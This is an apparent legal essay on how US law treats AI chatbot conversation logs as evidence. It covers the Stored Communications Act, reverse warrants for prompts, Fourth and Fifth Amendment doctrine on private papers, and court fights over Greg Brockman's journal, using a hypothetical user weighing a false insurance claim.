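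In August 2020 someone set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of one family. Video showed three masked figures. Detectives eventually obtained a warrant for information on anyone who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. Google found eight accounts, and further warrants led police to a group of teenagers that included Gavin Seymour.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that Seymour had a privacy interest in his search history under the state constitution. The third-party doctrine did not prevent this because Colorado's judges had refused in the early 1980s to follow *Miller* and *Smith* when interpreting that constitution. The court also held that he had a possessory interest in the history, so copying it was a seizure. Because people search in order to read and learn, a warrant for their searches affects free expression, and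 the court said judges must examine it with "scrupulous exactitude".

The court still ruled against Seymour. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no probable cause to suspect any particular user, but it admitted the evidence because the detectives had acted in good faith.

In the Pennsylvania case, a man abducted a woman from her home in 2016 and raped her. State police obtained a warrant for Google's records of anyone who had searched for her name or address in the preceding week. Someone had searched for the address twice a few hours before the attack, and the IP address led police to John Kurtz, who worked at the same prison as the victim's husband. He later confessed to attacking her and four other women.

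The lead opinion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), by Justice David Wecht, applied the third-party doctrine. Kurtz voluntarily typed his searches and sent them to Google. Google had warned him in its privacy policy that it collected such information, and Wecht thought it common knowledge that internet companies collect and sell data about what their users do. He distinguished *Carpenter* because a phone transmits its location whatever its owner does, whereas people don't have to search on Google and can take steps to hide their searches if they do, which Kurtz had not done.

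*Chatrie* seriously weakens two of these reasons. Chatrie had also opted in to a service whose provider warned its users about disclosure, and neither fact defeated his claim. A court would now find it hard to hold that a user keeps his privacy when he turns on Location History but abandons it when he types an address into a search box because a policy page told him so.

Two narrower arguments remain. *Chatrie* is formally about location, so a court could refuse to extend it to searches. A court could also reason that people address their searches to Google and want Google to use them, which nobody does with a location trail. Ruth faces the same objection. Pennsylvania's courts may therefore keep the result in *Kurtz* for a while, but they will need a better reason for it. Kurtz himself would gain little from a reversal, because the police had a warrant.

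Courts also have more to protect in prompts than in search queries. Kurtz's search was an address, but Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone discloses motive, the sequence of events and state of mind. They suggest that a challenge to a demand for chats may do better if it relies on the First Amendment as much as the Fourth, because the *Seymour* court relied on federal law when it discussed expression but not when it discussed privacy.

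### What the Stored Communications Act requires

A defendant may not need to rely on the Constitution if a statute already protects the log. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act because it doubted that the Fourth Amendment would protect data on other people's computers. A Senate committee warned, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that such data might have "no constitutional privacy protection" because a third-party operator controlled it.

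The Act covers two kinds of provider, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service, such as an email or messaging company, lets its users send or receive messages. A remote computing service, such as a cloud storage company, offers storage or processing to the public. In 1986 the typical remote computing service was a firm that processed other companies' payrolls on its mainframe.

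The Act separates the contents of a communication from other records and defines contents as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." The legal process the government needs depends on the kind of data, the kind of service and the age of the message.

| What investigators want | Least that the Act requires | In Ruth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, IP addresses, means of payment | Subpoena | Her login on Tuesday night |
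| Other records that are not contents | Court order, on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material | Her settings, for example |
| Contents in an electronic communication service's "electronic storage" for 180 days or less | Warrant | Her conversation, if ChatGPT is this kind of service |
| Older contents, and contents that a remote computing service holds | Subpoena or court order with notice to the user, or a warrant without notice | Her conversation, if ChatGPT is only a remote computing service |

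The 180-day cutoff dates from a time when storage was expensive and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. *Warshak* led providers to demand warrants for all contents, which left the last row with almost no practical effect. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant for contents. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar who has closely followed warrants to AI companies, calls this requirement standard. She argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that the Act itself requires it of chatbot companies.

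A different part of the Act applies when no government agency is asking. A covered provider generally may not disclose contents to anyone. The Act makes exceptions for consent, emergencies and a few other cases, but not for a subpoena in a civil suit. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* therefore treats the Act as an obstacle that lawyers must work around to get an opponent's AI data. If the Act covers ChatGPT, Ruth's brother can't get the Tuesday conversation from OpenAI without her consent, and has to demand it from her. He could still get her login times from OpenAI, since the Act lets a provider give private parties records other than contents.

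A court will not exclude evidence merely because investigators broke the Act, according to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, Perkins Coie's summary of a panel at a 2026 privacy conference. To keep a log from the jury, the defendant has to show that investigators violated the Fourth Amendment.

### Whether a chatbot is either kind of service

Pfefferkorn thinks a conversation with a chatbot is plainly an electronic communication. For more than twenty years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer answers. They have treated search terms and web form entries as the contents of communications. She sees no difference when the website is ChatGPT, and she counts the model's replies as contents too. She quotes the surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the legislative history that a prompt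 is a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant".

The panellists in Perkins Coie's summary agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated.

"Electronic storage" covers temporary copies made during transmission, and backup copies. Ruth's chat history is a lasting record that she returns to, so it isn't clearly either. The section on remote computing covers contents only if the provider is authorised to access them solely for storage and processing. If OpenAI's terms let it train models on Ruth's chats, an opponent can argue that the section doesn't cover them. A California appeals court reasoned this way about Snap and Meta in 2024, because both companies used customers' content for their own business, and the state's Supreme Court then took up the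 case.

The Stored Communications Act also lets a provider disclose a message if its sender or intended recipient consents. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of everything a user types, it can arguably consent to disclosure without the user's agreement. Whether the company is a carrier of the messages or a party to the conversation therefore matters under the statute as well as under the Fourth Amendment.

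On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence over the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in February. OpenAI wanted Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs kept under seal. Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, but held back conversations about making weapons and explosives.

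The court found that OpenAI had not met its burden of justifying the sealing of court documents, but it did not hold that the Act can never apply to a chatbot. The user was dead, and no one with a privacy interest of their own had appeared in the case. Still, the next party to subpoena OpenAI for someone's chats will cite the ruling.

The plaintiffs in that case care about what ChatGPT wrote to a user who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems, so Corley refused to redact sexual material from the logs. In a prosecution, a chat log serves as the user's confession, but in a lawsuit against the provider it is also a record of how the company's product behaved. That use brings it much closer to an ordinary business record, and the user's most private passages become public along with the replies.

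### A warrant for whoever asked about Sherlock Holmes

The dispute over definitions has not stopped federal agents from using the Act. In 2025 an undercover investigator was in contact with a man believed to run a child abuse website, but could identify him only by his username. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts with the replies, neither of which related to the crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

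In September 2025 federal authorities in Maine obtained a warrant that described a ChatGPT account by prompts its user had entered, the replies, and an approximate date, 18 April. It ordered OpenAI to supply the user's name, credentials, session history, IP addresses and other identifying details for that month. Forbes, which discovered the case, called the warrant the "first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data", according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The case is now known as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

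Investigators usually name a person in a warrant and request that person's words. Lawyers call this one a reverse warrant because the agents already had the conversation and wanted to identify the user. The conversation was useless as evidence of the crime, but it could help them find the account. Few people are likely to have typed that question in one week of April, and a chatbot rarely produces the same long reply twice, so the reply was almost enough to identify the conversation.

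The affidavit cited the parts of the Stored Communications Act that deal with both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn reads this as something like a concession by the federal government that the Act covers ChatGPT, but she admits the agent may have copied the paragraph from his usual template for email warrants.

She is more concerned by what the warrant revealed about OpenAI's capabilities. If the company can find the one account that entered a particular prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a more common one. When Stanford CIS first examined the warrant, it asked, among other things, how far back OpenAI could search and whether free and paid accounts differed. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the user account or accounts "unambiguously". It is unclear how the company would apply this rule to a prompt that hundreds of people had typed.

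Google has already faced that problem with search queries. Records unsealed in June 2026 show that it fought a warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the headquarters of the two main political parties before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but called this one "grossly overbroad". New kinds of warrants can spread quickly. After Google began answering geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, according to Pfefferkorn.

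The Congressional Research Service found no binding decision on reverse warrants for prompts. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Perkins Coie panel thought judges would view a precise demand for chats more favorably than a list of common search terms, and the Sherlock Holmes warrant was about as precise as a warrant can be.

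A broad warrant for chatbot conversations would be worse than one for search queries. Suppose police noticed a run of false laptop claims in Ruth's city and asked OpenAI to identify everyone there who had discussed claiming for a broken laptop. The list would include people who asked, read the warning and dropped the idea. If Ruth had never returned on Thursday, she would be on it too. A broad warrant for search queries would also catch people who were only curious, but a query seldom shows the police that a person was tempted and then decided against it.

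### Warrants for known suspects

Most demands so far have been conventional. The government already had a suspect and wanted his chats. *United States v. Kim* is the best example, because the defendant tried to stop the warrant. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with misleading investors and misappropriating their money. His lawyers planned to raise the issue of gambling disorder, so his private chats might have been directly relevant to the defence.

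On 15 June 2026 they asked the court to quash the demand to OpenAI. They argued that it was too broad, that its dates were wrong, and that the results would reveal work product and the substance of Kim's communications with his lawyers (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). The same day, Judge Lorna Schofield ordered OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

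Prosecutors replied that a chatbot is not a lawyer and gives no legal advice, and that its users can't reasonably expect confidentiality. Months earlier, the judge in *Heppner*, another Manhattan case, had accepted a similar argument about conversations with Claude. Schofield refused to quash the warrant but did not decide the privilege question, and she left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

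This ruling is procedural, but it has a real drawback for the user. Someone has to read a log to separate the privileged parts from the rest, even if a separate team does this and keeps those parts from the trial prosecutors. Schofield did not need to decide whether Kim had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his chats, because the government had the warrant that the Fourth Amendment would have required if he did.

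The prosecution over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles shows why investigators want these logs. Prosecutors accuse a man of starting the Lachman fire on New Year's Day 2025, and say it smouldered underground and flared up a week later as the Palisades fire. The charging documents cite his question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors suggested that he was preparing an innocent explanation. They also cited an image of a burning forest and a fleeing crowd that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier.

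The two prompts are very different as evidence. The question about cigarettes concerns the event itself, and its timing makes it significant, although a worried smoker might have typed the same words. The picture is a work of imagination, and many people ask for dystopian pictures and never set a fire. A jury may give such a picture too much weight because it is so vivid. A prosecutor could use a paper sketchbook the same way, but sketchbooks are rare, while a provider by default keeps and dates every image a user requests.

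### How often it happens

*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites an August 2026 Washington Post report that found at least 12 court cases in two years in which private chats had become evidence. The count is a minimum because many filings are sealed or never reach a reporter.

Some of the twelve are civil cases, which don't involve warrants. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, the Post's article by Waldvogel and De Vynck, describes a teenager known as R.K.C. who had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over what he called years of social media addiction. In October 2024 he told ChatGPT that his father had said he would get a million-dollar settlement, and asked what that meant. The message ended up in the court file. A child might once have asked a relative the same question in person, leaving no written record. By late July 2026 his lawyers had settled with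 three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, partly out of concern about whether he could get through a long trial.

OpenAI's statistics count only requests from governments. Requests for content and for other account data both rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Content requests made up roughly a fifth of the total in both periods, so investigators still mostly ask who a user is and when they logged in. Before the latest figures came out, Pfefferkorn called the numbers "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose weekly users make up more than a tenth of the world's population. They are still very small relative to the number of users, but a warrant like the Sherlock Holmes one counts as a single request however many conversations the company has to search.

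### The case for a strict rule and the case for access

The rulings described here do not settle whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories, a question the Congressional Research Service found undecided in May 2026. *Kim* concerned whether to stop a warrant, and the Tumbler Ridge ruling concerned sealing. In June 2026 a New York state judge quashed a private litigant's subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, but on work-product grounds, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

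The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still considers the answer obvious. It argued in December 2025 that the Fourth Amendment has protected the contents of private communications for over a century and that prompts are no different. Its examples are questions about getting abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and escaping an abusive partner. People who expect the police to read such questions will stop asking them. EFF's claim that the protection "already exists" was too confident, because *Kurtz* rejected such protection for search queries the same month.

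Prosecutors have a reasonable argument for access. People choose to type to a company, and the company's system reads and uses what they type. In the New York Times copyright litigation, a federal judge distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose calls had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, as the National Law Review reports. He was deciding what OpenAI had to produce in a civil suit, but prosecutors could easily use the phrase in criminal cases. The logs are also unusually good evidence. Intent is often the hardest thing to prove in a fraud case, and a log like Ruth's records it with timestamps. In Maine, a stray remark about a prompt gave agents a way to look for a man they knew only by his username.

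None of this is a strong reason to do without a warrant, and federal agents have been getting them. The Maine agents and the prosecutors in *Kim* got warrants, and the FBI got one for a suspect's prompts to Grok. If Ruth's insurer reports her, the police can probably show probable cause within a day. A strict warrant rule would barely slow investigators who already have a suspect, and it would protect users of companies whose policies are looser than OpenAI's.

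The disagreement is over how much a warrant should cover. EFF wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, notify users before complying, and publish how many bulk orders they receive. The request for notice matters most in practice. Kim could challenge the warrant because he knew about it before OpenAI answered. When a company searches all its stored conversations for a phrase, it can notify the users whose chats match, but the other users whose chats it searched will probably never find out.

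## Private diaries in American courts

Much of what Ruth typed on Tuesday night reads more like a diary entry than an email or a search. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that forcing a man to give up his private papers amounted to forcing him to testify. The Court dismantled that rule between 1973 and 1984 in cases about tax and business records, and lower courts then extended the change to diaries. In 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal of its president, Greg Brockman.

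### The glass invoice

*Boyd v. United States* (1886) arose from a dispute over imported plate glass. E. A. Boyd & Sons, a New York firm, supplied glass for a federal building in Philadelphia, and the government let it import replacement glass duty-free. Officials later suspected that the firm had imported more than it was owed. They seized 35 cases, and a judge ordered the firm to produce the invoice for an earlier shipment. Under an 1874 statute, a court could treat a refusal as an admission of whatever the government said the document would prove. The Boyds produced the invoice under protest and lost the glass.

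Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for the Court, reversed. He relied on an English case of 1765, in which the king's messengers had broken into the house of the writer John Entick and carried off his papers. The judge, Lord Camden, had called a man's papers his "dearest property". Bradley could not see that seizing someone's private papers as evidence was "substantially different from compelling him to be a witness against himself". In his view the order violated both the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. A warrant would not have helped, because he objected to any use of the papers against their owner. Two justices agreed only about the Fifth Amendment, reasoning that there had been no search.

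Bradley protected the invoice because it belonged to the Boyds, though it was an ordinary commercial document that revealed nothing intimate. His rule therefore covered account books as fully as diaries, and it became hard to keep once the federal government began to regulate business and needed to see companies' books. In 1906 the Court denied corporations the Fifth Amendment privilege. In *Warden v. Hayden* (1967) it let officers with a warrant seize things that were merely evidence, where earlier cases had limited them to contraband, stolen goods and the tools of a crime. The evidence in *Hayden* was clothing, and the Court left open whether some evidence was by its nature immune from search.

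### Couch, Fisher, Andresen and Doe

Lillian Couch owned a restaurant and had given her financial records to the same accountant since 1955. In 1969 a tax agent served a summons on the accountant, who gave the records to Couch's lawyer at her request. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), Justice Lewis Powell held that she had no Fifth Amendment claim, because the government had demanded nothing from her. He wrote that the privilege "adheres basically to the person, not to information that may incriminate him". Couch still owned the records, but possession mattered more than ownership, because an order to produce papers forces the person who has them to act.

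Powell left an exception for owners who have given up possession of their papers so briefly or trivially that they are still the ones being compelled. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, wanted courts to consider what the papers contained. He thought diaries and letters that record only the writer's own thoughts deserved the most protection.

*Fisher v. United States* (1976), decided on the same day as *Miller*, went further. Taxpayers under investigation had obtained their accountants' workpapers and given them to their lawyers. Justice Byron White reasoned that the Fifth Amendment applies only when the government compels a person to make a statement. The government had not compelled anyone to write the workpapers. The summons required someone to hand them over, but it did not make the taxpayer "restate, repeat, or affirm the truth" of what they contained. White wrote that several of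 *Boyd*'s declarations had "not stood the test of time".

White's reasoning about voluntary writing covers diaries as well as workpapers, but he did not apply it to diaries. The workpapers were not the taxpayers' own private papers, and in a footnote he set aside the "special problems of privacy" that a subpoena for a personal diary might raise. He did accept that handing over papers can itself be a kind of testimony.

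Two months later the Court considered searches under warrant in *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976). Investigators suspected Peter Andresen, a property lawyer, of selling a building plot by lying about the debts secured on it. They searched his offices with warrants and took files containing his incriminating statements. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, upheld the seizure. Andresen had written the statements voluntarily, and during the search he "was not asked to say or to do anything". Prosecutors used a handwriting expert to prove that the notes were his. Officers with a warrant could therefore take a document even if its writer could have refused to produce it.

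Blackmun also warned that officers looking for particular papers have to read innocent ones to find them, so he told judges and officials to keep the intrusion as small as they could. His warning applies well to chat logs.

In *United States v. Doe* (1984), a grand jury investigating corruption in local government contracts subpoenaed the owner of several small businesses for their records. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the contents of the records, because he had created them voluntarily, but did protect the act of producing them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that the Amendment gives "absolutely no protection for the contents of private papers of any kind". She thought *Fisher* had ended *Boyd*'s authority. Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, replied that the case concerned business records and decided nothing about private ones.

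The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question since. O'Connor's sentence is only one justice's view, but White's reasoning supports it. If the Fifth Amendment protects only compelled statements, it does not protect a voluntary one, however private.

### A calendar and a senator's diary

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied that reasoning to a personal document in 1993. A man under investigation had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a copy of his calendar and testified about it. A grand jury then demanded the original. The majority held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of voluntarily written documents, whether business or personal. The dissenting judge would have kept some protection for private papers.

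The following year a federal judge in Washington considered the diary of Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon, whom the Senate's ethics committee was investigating. Many women had accused him of sexual misconduct. For years he had dictated the diary to tape for his secretary to type, and it ran to more than 8,000 pages. He mentioned it during questioning, and at first he let the committee's lawyers read it with the passages on medical, legal and family matters covered. He stopped cooperating after they found entries suggesting a different kind of wrongdoing, involving lobbyists and a job for his former wife. The committee subpoenaed the diary from 1989 onwards, and the Senate voted 94–6 to enforce the subpoena.

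In *Senate Select Committee on Ethics v. Packwood* (1994), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson enforced the committee's subpoena for Packwood's diary. The Fifth Amendment did not protect its contents because Packwood had written it voluntarily. He had also told the committee that the diary existed and was his, so the act of handing it over would disclose nothing new. Jackson took the Fourth Amendment claim more seriously but found the demand reasonable because the committee had good grounds to think the diary relevant. Kenneth Starr, a former judge serving as independent examiner, would cover the private passages. Chief Justice William Rehnquist refused to delay the order. Packwood resigned in 1995, after the committee accused him of altering the diary once he expected a demand for it.

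The diary's privacy therefore affected how the committee read it but did not stop the committee from getting it. In 1999 the full Eighth Circuit rejected a Fifth Amendment claim over a murder defendant's journal.

There is still some room to argue that intimate papers are different. Other federal courts have noted that the Supreme Court never settled the question, and the Third Circuit read *Fisher* in 1980 as leaving private papers protected. New Jersey's highest court held in 1986 that protection under the state's common law still depends on a document's contents and covers papers within a person's private sphere, though it found that a businessman's records fell outside that sphere. A defendant in New Jersey with a real diary has a much better argument than one relying on federal law alone.

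### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others. He had kept a journal since 2010, when he was deciding what to study in college, and typed it on his laptop because he found it helped him think. Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes hundreds of pages of the journal. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman who he had written it for, and he answered, "Myself".

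Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He sued Altman and Brockman for turning it into a business, and his lawyers got Brockman's journal in discovery. It became public in January 2026, when they quoted it in court papers. MLex (2025) reported an earlier order requiring another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, to produce "the Brockman memo", which was a memo about Brockman, not his journal.

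The most damaging entry dates from 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison to OpenAI, had emailed Musk two months earlier that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

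Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the entry when she refused to end the case before trial. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright suits, reproduces the passage. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk. She had to decide only whether a jury could read them that way.

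OpenAI complained of cherry-picking and published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It includes the next line of the entry, in which Brockman drafts something he could honestly tell Musk: "right now we have these concerns". According to OpenAI, Musk had asked the founders to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and they did not agree because Brockman thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the company. Further on, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's lawyers also quoted that line, as proof that Brockman knew what he was doing.

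If OpenAI's reading is right, the entry shows a man persuading himself not to lie, as Ruth did on Tuesday. People who think in writing put down options they later reject, and an opponent trying to prove intent will quote them. The entry also records, somewhat like minutes, what Altman, Sutskever and Musk said in meetings, so it is hard to call the journal wholly private or wholly a work record.

The judge's pretrial rulings suggest that intimacy counted for little. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) decided ten motions to exclude evidence, none of which concerned the journal. Musk wanted to exclude evidence about his private life. The judge barred questions about whether he had used ketamine, because the defendants could point to nothing else in the record suggesting that he had. But she allowed questions about his relationship with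 Zilis, which his own lawyer said was "at times" romantic, because it was relevant to her credibility and her role as a go-between. In both rulings she asked what the evidence would prove.

### The second demand for the journal

After Musk's filings revealed the journal, the plaintiffs in the New York Times copyright litigation in Manhattan, including the publisher Ziff Davis and a group of authors, sought the parts that bore on their case. Their lawyers at Susman Godfrey (2026) made the request in a letter to the court dated 30 January 2026.

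The lawyers argued that the journal was relevant to fair use, OpenAI's main defence, because courts consider whether a use of copyrighted work is commercial. In 2017 Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The lawyers said this showed that he had built the company for money and not, as OpenAI claimed, to benefit humanity. The argument is a stretch, since a founder's hope of getting rich is weak evidence that training a model on newspaper articles is a commercial use. But the test for discovery is loose, and the journal also discussed the change to a for-profit company.

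The dispute over control matters more for other people's private notes. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and OpenAI said it might be unable to collect what press reports called a personal diary. The lawyers replied that OpenAI had not claimed to have asked Brockman for it. He was the company's current president, he used the journal to think about work, and he had already produced it in Musk's case. They cited a 2005 decision in which the same court refused to accept that a company lacked control over a former employee's journal when it had never asked him for it.

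Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation* that OpenAI called the demand unwarranted and a "severe invasion of privacy," even though excerpts were already public. OpenAI's objection has some force, because a person who has had ten sentences made public still has an interest in keeping the remaining hundreds of pages private.

On 9 March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the motion to compel the journal, along with a demand for millions of users' chat logs, in a short order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she ordered "portions" of it and would give her reasons later. Without those reasons, the order is weak authority on how private a journal is, but it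 does show that the objection failed even for a journal its owner had written for nobody else.

In May, Musk's lawyers read entries from Brockman's journal to the jury over two days. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Steven Molo, one of the lawyers, later questioned him about the "$1B" entry, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports. Brockman said that having everyone read the journal was "very painful" but that he was not ashamed of anything in it. He had stopped writing about OpenAI there in 2023.

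OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding. The jurors therefore never had to decide what the entries proved. Although Brockman won, Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the transcript of his deposition in Musk's case. When the company left out the exhibits that Musk's lawyers had used in the depositions, she threatened it with a penalty of $100 a day, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports.

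Prosecutors use private notes in the same way. Cohen notes that prosecutors in the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, obtained his top lieutenant's journal. They also had a list, marked confidential, that Bankman-Fried had written to himself and introduced as "random probably bad ideas."

### What this leaves of Ruth's claim

Under *Fisher*, the Fifth Amendment gives Ruth's log no extra protection for being intimate, because she typed it voluntarily. Her hour of messages about her brother is no more protected than a question about her deductible. ChatGPT's questions about the quarrel did not compel her, even if her lawyer points out that they drew her out, because the compulsion has to come from the government and she could have closed the app at any time.

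If police serve a warrant on OpenAI, Ruth is in the position of both Couch and Andresen. *Andresen* also covers whatever officers with a warrant can read on her phone without her help. Against the demand on OpenAI, she could try Powell's exception by arguing that she never really gave up the log, since she can open, export or delete it at any time. That fairly describes how people use chat histories, but the argument probably fails because the exception protects owners whom the order still personally compels, and OpenAI can comply without Ruth doing anything. The same facts help her much more under the Fourth Amendment, where *Chatrie* treated a record that users can consult and edit as a kind of personal journal.

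Brockman's case is the better guide to what Ruth's brother or the insurer could get. The Tuesday conversation is plainly relevant to both disputes, so her best hope is to limit the order to the relevant passages, as the copyright plaintiffs' own request did, or to have a neutral person mask the rest, as Starr did with Packwood's diary. Wang's order should also worry people who use a personal chatbot account to think through work problems, because their employer's opponents can argue that the employer must at least ask them for the chats.

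### Should courts revive Boyd?

The historical case for *Boyd* starts with the word "witness". Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, wrote in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) that in the eighteenth century the word could mean anyone who gives evidence, including someone who hands over a document. Several early state constitutions protected people from having to "give evidence" against themselves, and English judges had already refused to make defendants produce incriminating papers. The law professor Richard Nagareda had argued the point at length in 1999, and Justice Neil Gorsuch mentioned the argument with interest in his *Carpenter* dissent.

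One objection is that the argument would protect too much evidence. If a witness is anyone who furnishes evidence, a suspect could refuse to give blood or fingerprints, and a company's owner could refuse to produce accounts showing that he cheated his customers. Defenders can answer that taking blood requires a person only to submit, whereas producing a document requires him to act. But producing the accounts also requires the owner to act, so defenders would have to accept that many frauds become harder to prove, as they were under Bradley's rule.

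Brennan and Marshall argued instead from privacy. In *Fisher*, Brennan described a person's private papers as an extension of the person. People think by writing, and someone who knows that a prosecutor may read the page will write less honestly or not at all. This is a strong argument for protecting diaries, and it applies equally to Ruth's Tuesday conversation. It doesn't depend on eighteenth-century dictionary definitions, and it would leave invoices unprotected.

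White answered that the framers dealt with privacy in the Fourth Amendment, which allows the government to search if it has a good enough reason. The Fifth Amendment allows no such balancing. If it covered private writing, a detailed confession to murder in a diary could not be subpoenaed. Courts would also have to decide what counts as private. Brockman recorded his doubts, his finances and his colleagues' remarks on the same pages, so someone would have to read every page to separate them.

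Neither argument would help Ruth much if a court accepted it only for the Fifth Amendment. She could refuse to export her chats, but the police would get them from OpenAI. Nagareda accepted that officers may seize papers, since the owner then gives nothing. To protect OpenAI's copy, a court would also have to accept the other half of *Boyd*, in which Bradley treated the taking of private papers as an unreasonable search even with a court's approval. The historian supports that half by pointing to the outrage over raids like the one on Entick, which shaped the Fourth Amendment. But the amendment lists papers alongside houses and effects and allows warrants for all of them. Neither Thomas nor Gorsuch has proposed forbidding warrants for papers, and a court that did so would again protect invoices like the Boyds' as well as chat logs like Ruth's.

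## Passwords and locked devices

Even after *Fisher*, the Fifth Amendment may help Ruth if someone orders her to hand over the log or unlock the phone that holds it. Courts have applied this narrower right to passwords for more than a decade, but they disagree about when a judge may order someone to unlock a device.

### Handing over as testimony

Justice White reasoned in *Fisher* that a person who obeys a subpoena for papers concedes, without speaking, that the papers exist, that he has them and that he believes they are the ones the subpoena describes. If any of these concessions could help to convict him, he may be able to refuse under the act-of-production doctrine.

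The taxpayers in *Fisher* still lost, because the tax agents already knew that the workpapers existed and where they were, and the accountants who had written them could identify them in court. By admitting that he had the papers, a taxpayer would have added "little or nothing to the sum total of the Government's information". White called their existence and location a "foregone conclusion", which gave the exception its name.

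In *Doe v. United States* (1988), which involved a different Doe from the 1984 case, the government wanted records from foreign banks that would not release them without the customer's consent. A court ordered Doe to sign 12 consent forms, worded to cover any account he might have without stating that he had one. The Supreme Court held that signing was not testimonial because it did not indicate whether any account existed.

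Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the government may force a suspect to surrender the key to a strongbox, but not to reveal the combination to his wall safe. The majority accepted the comparison but thought the forms were more like the key.

Twelve years later Stevens wrote for the Court in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell had pleaded guilty to fraud over his billing at an Arkansas law firm and had promised to help the Whitewater investigation, which concerned property dealings linked to President Clinton. The independent counsel, Kenneth Starr, served him in prison with a subpoena for 11 categories of documents. One covered "any and all" records of money that he or his family had received over three years. Hubbell refused until he was granted immunity for the act of producing the papers, then turned over 13,120 pages. Starr's office found evidence of unrelated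 tax offences in the papers and charged him again.

In United States v. Hubbell, prosecutors argued that they would never need to tell a jury where the subpoenaed papers came from. Eight justices still ordered the charges dismissed. Justice Stevens wrote that the papers had not arrived like "manna from heaven". Hubbell had used "the contents of his own mind" to pick them out, which Stevens compared to telling an inquisitor the combination to a safe. The foregone-conclusion exception did not apply because prosecutors had not known that these papers existed, and Stevens rejected the argument that any businessman can be expected to have such records.

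If a grand jury subpoenaed Ruth instead of OpenAI for all her conversations with any chatbot about insurance, debts or electronics, she would have to search her history and decide which ones fit. Handing them over would confirm that they exist and are hers. If prosecutors knew of none beforehand, her position would be very close to Hubbell's. She could refuse unless they gave her immunity, which would also stop them from using any evidence the chats led them to.

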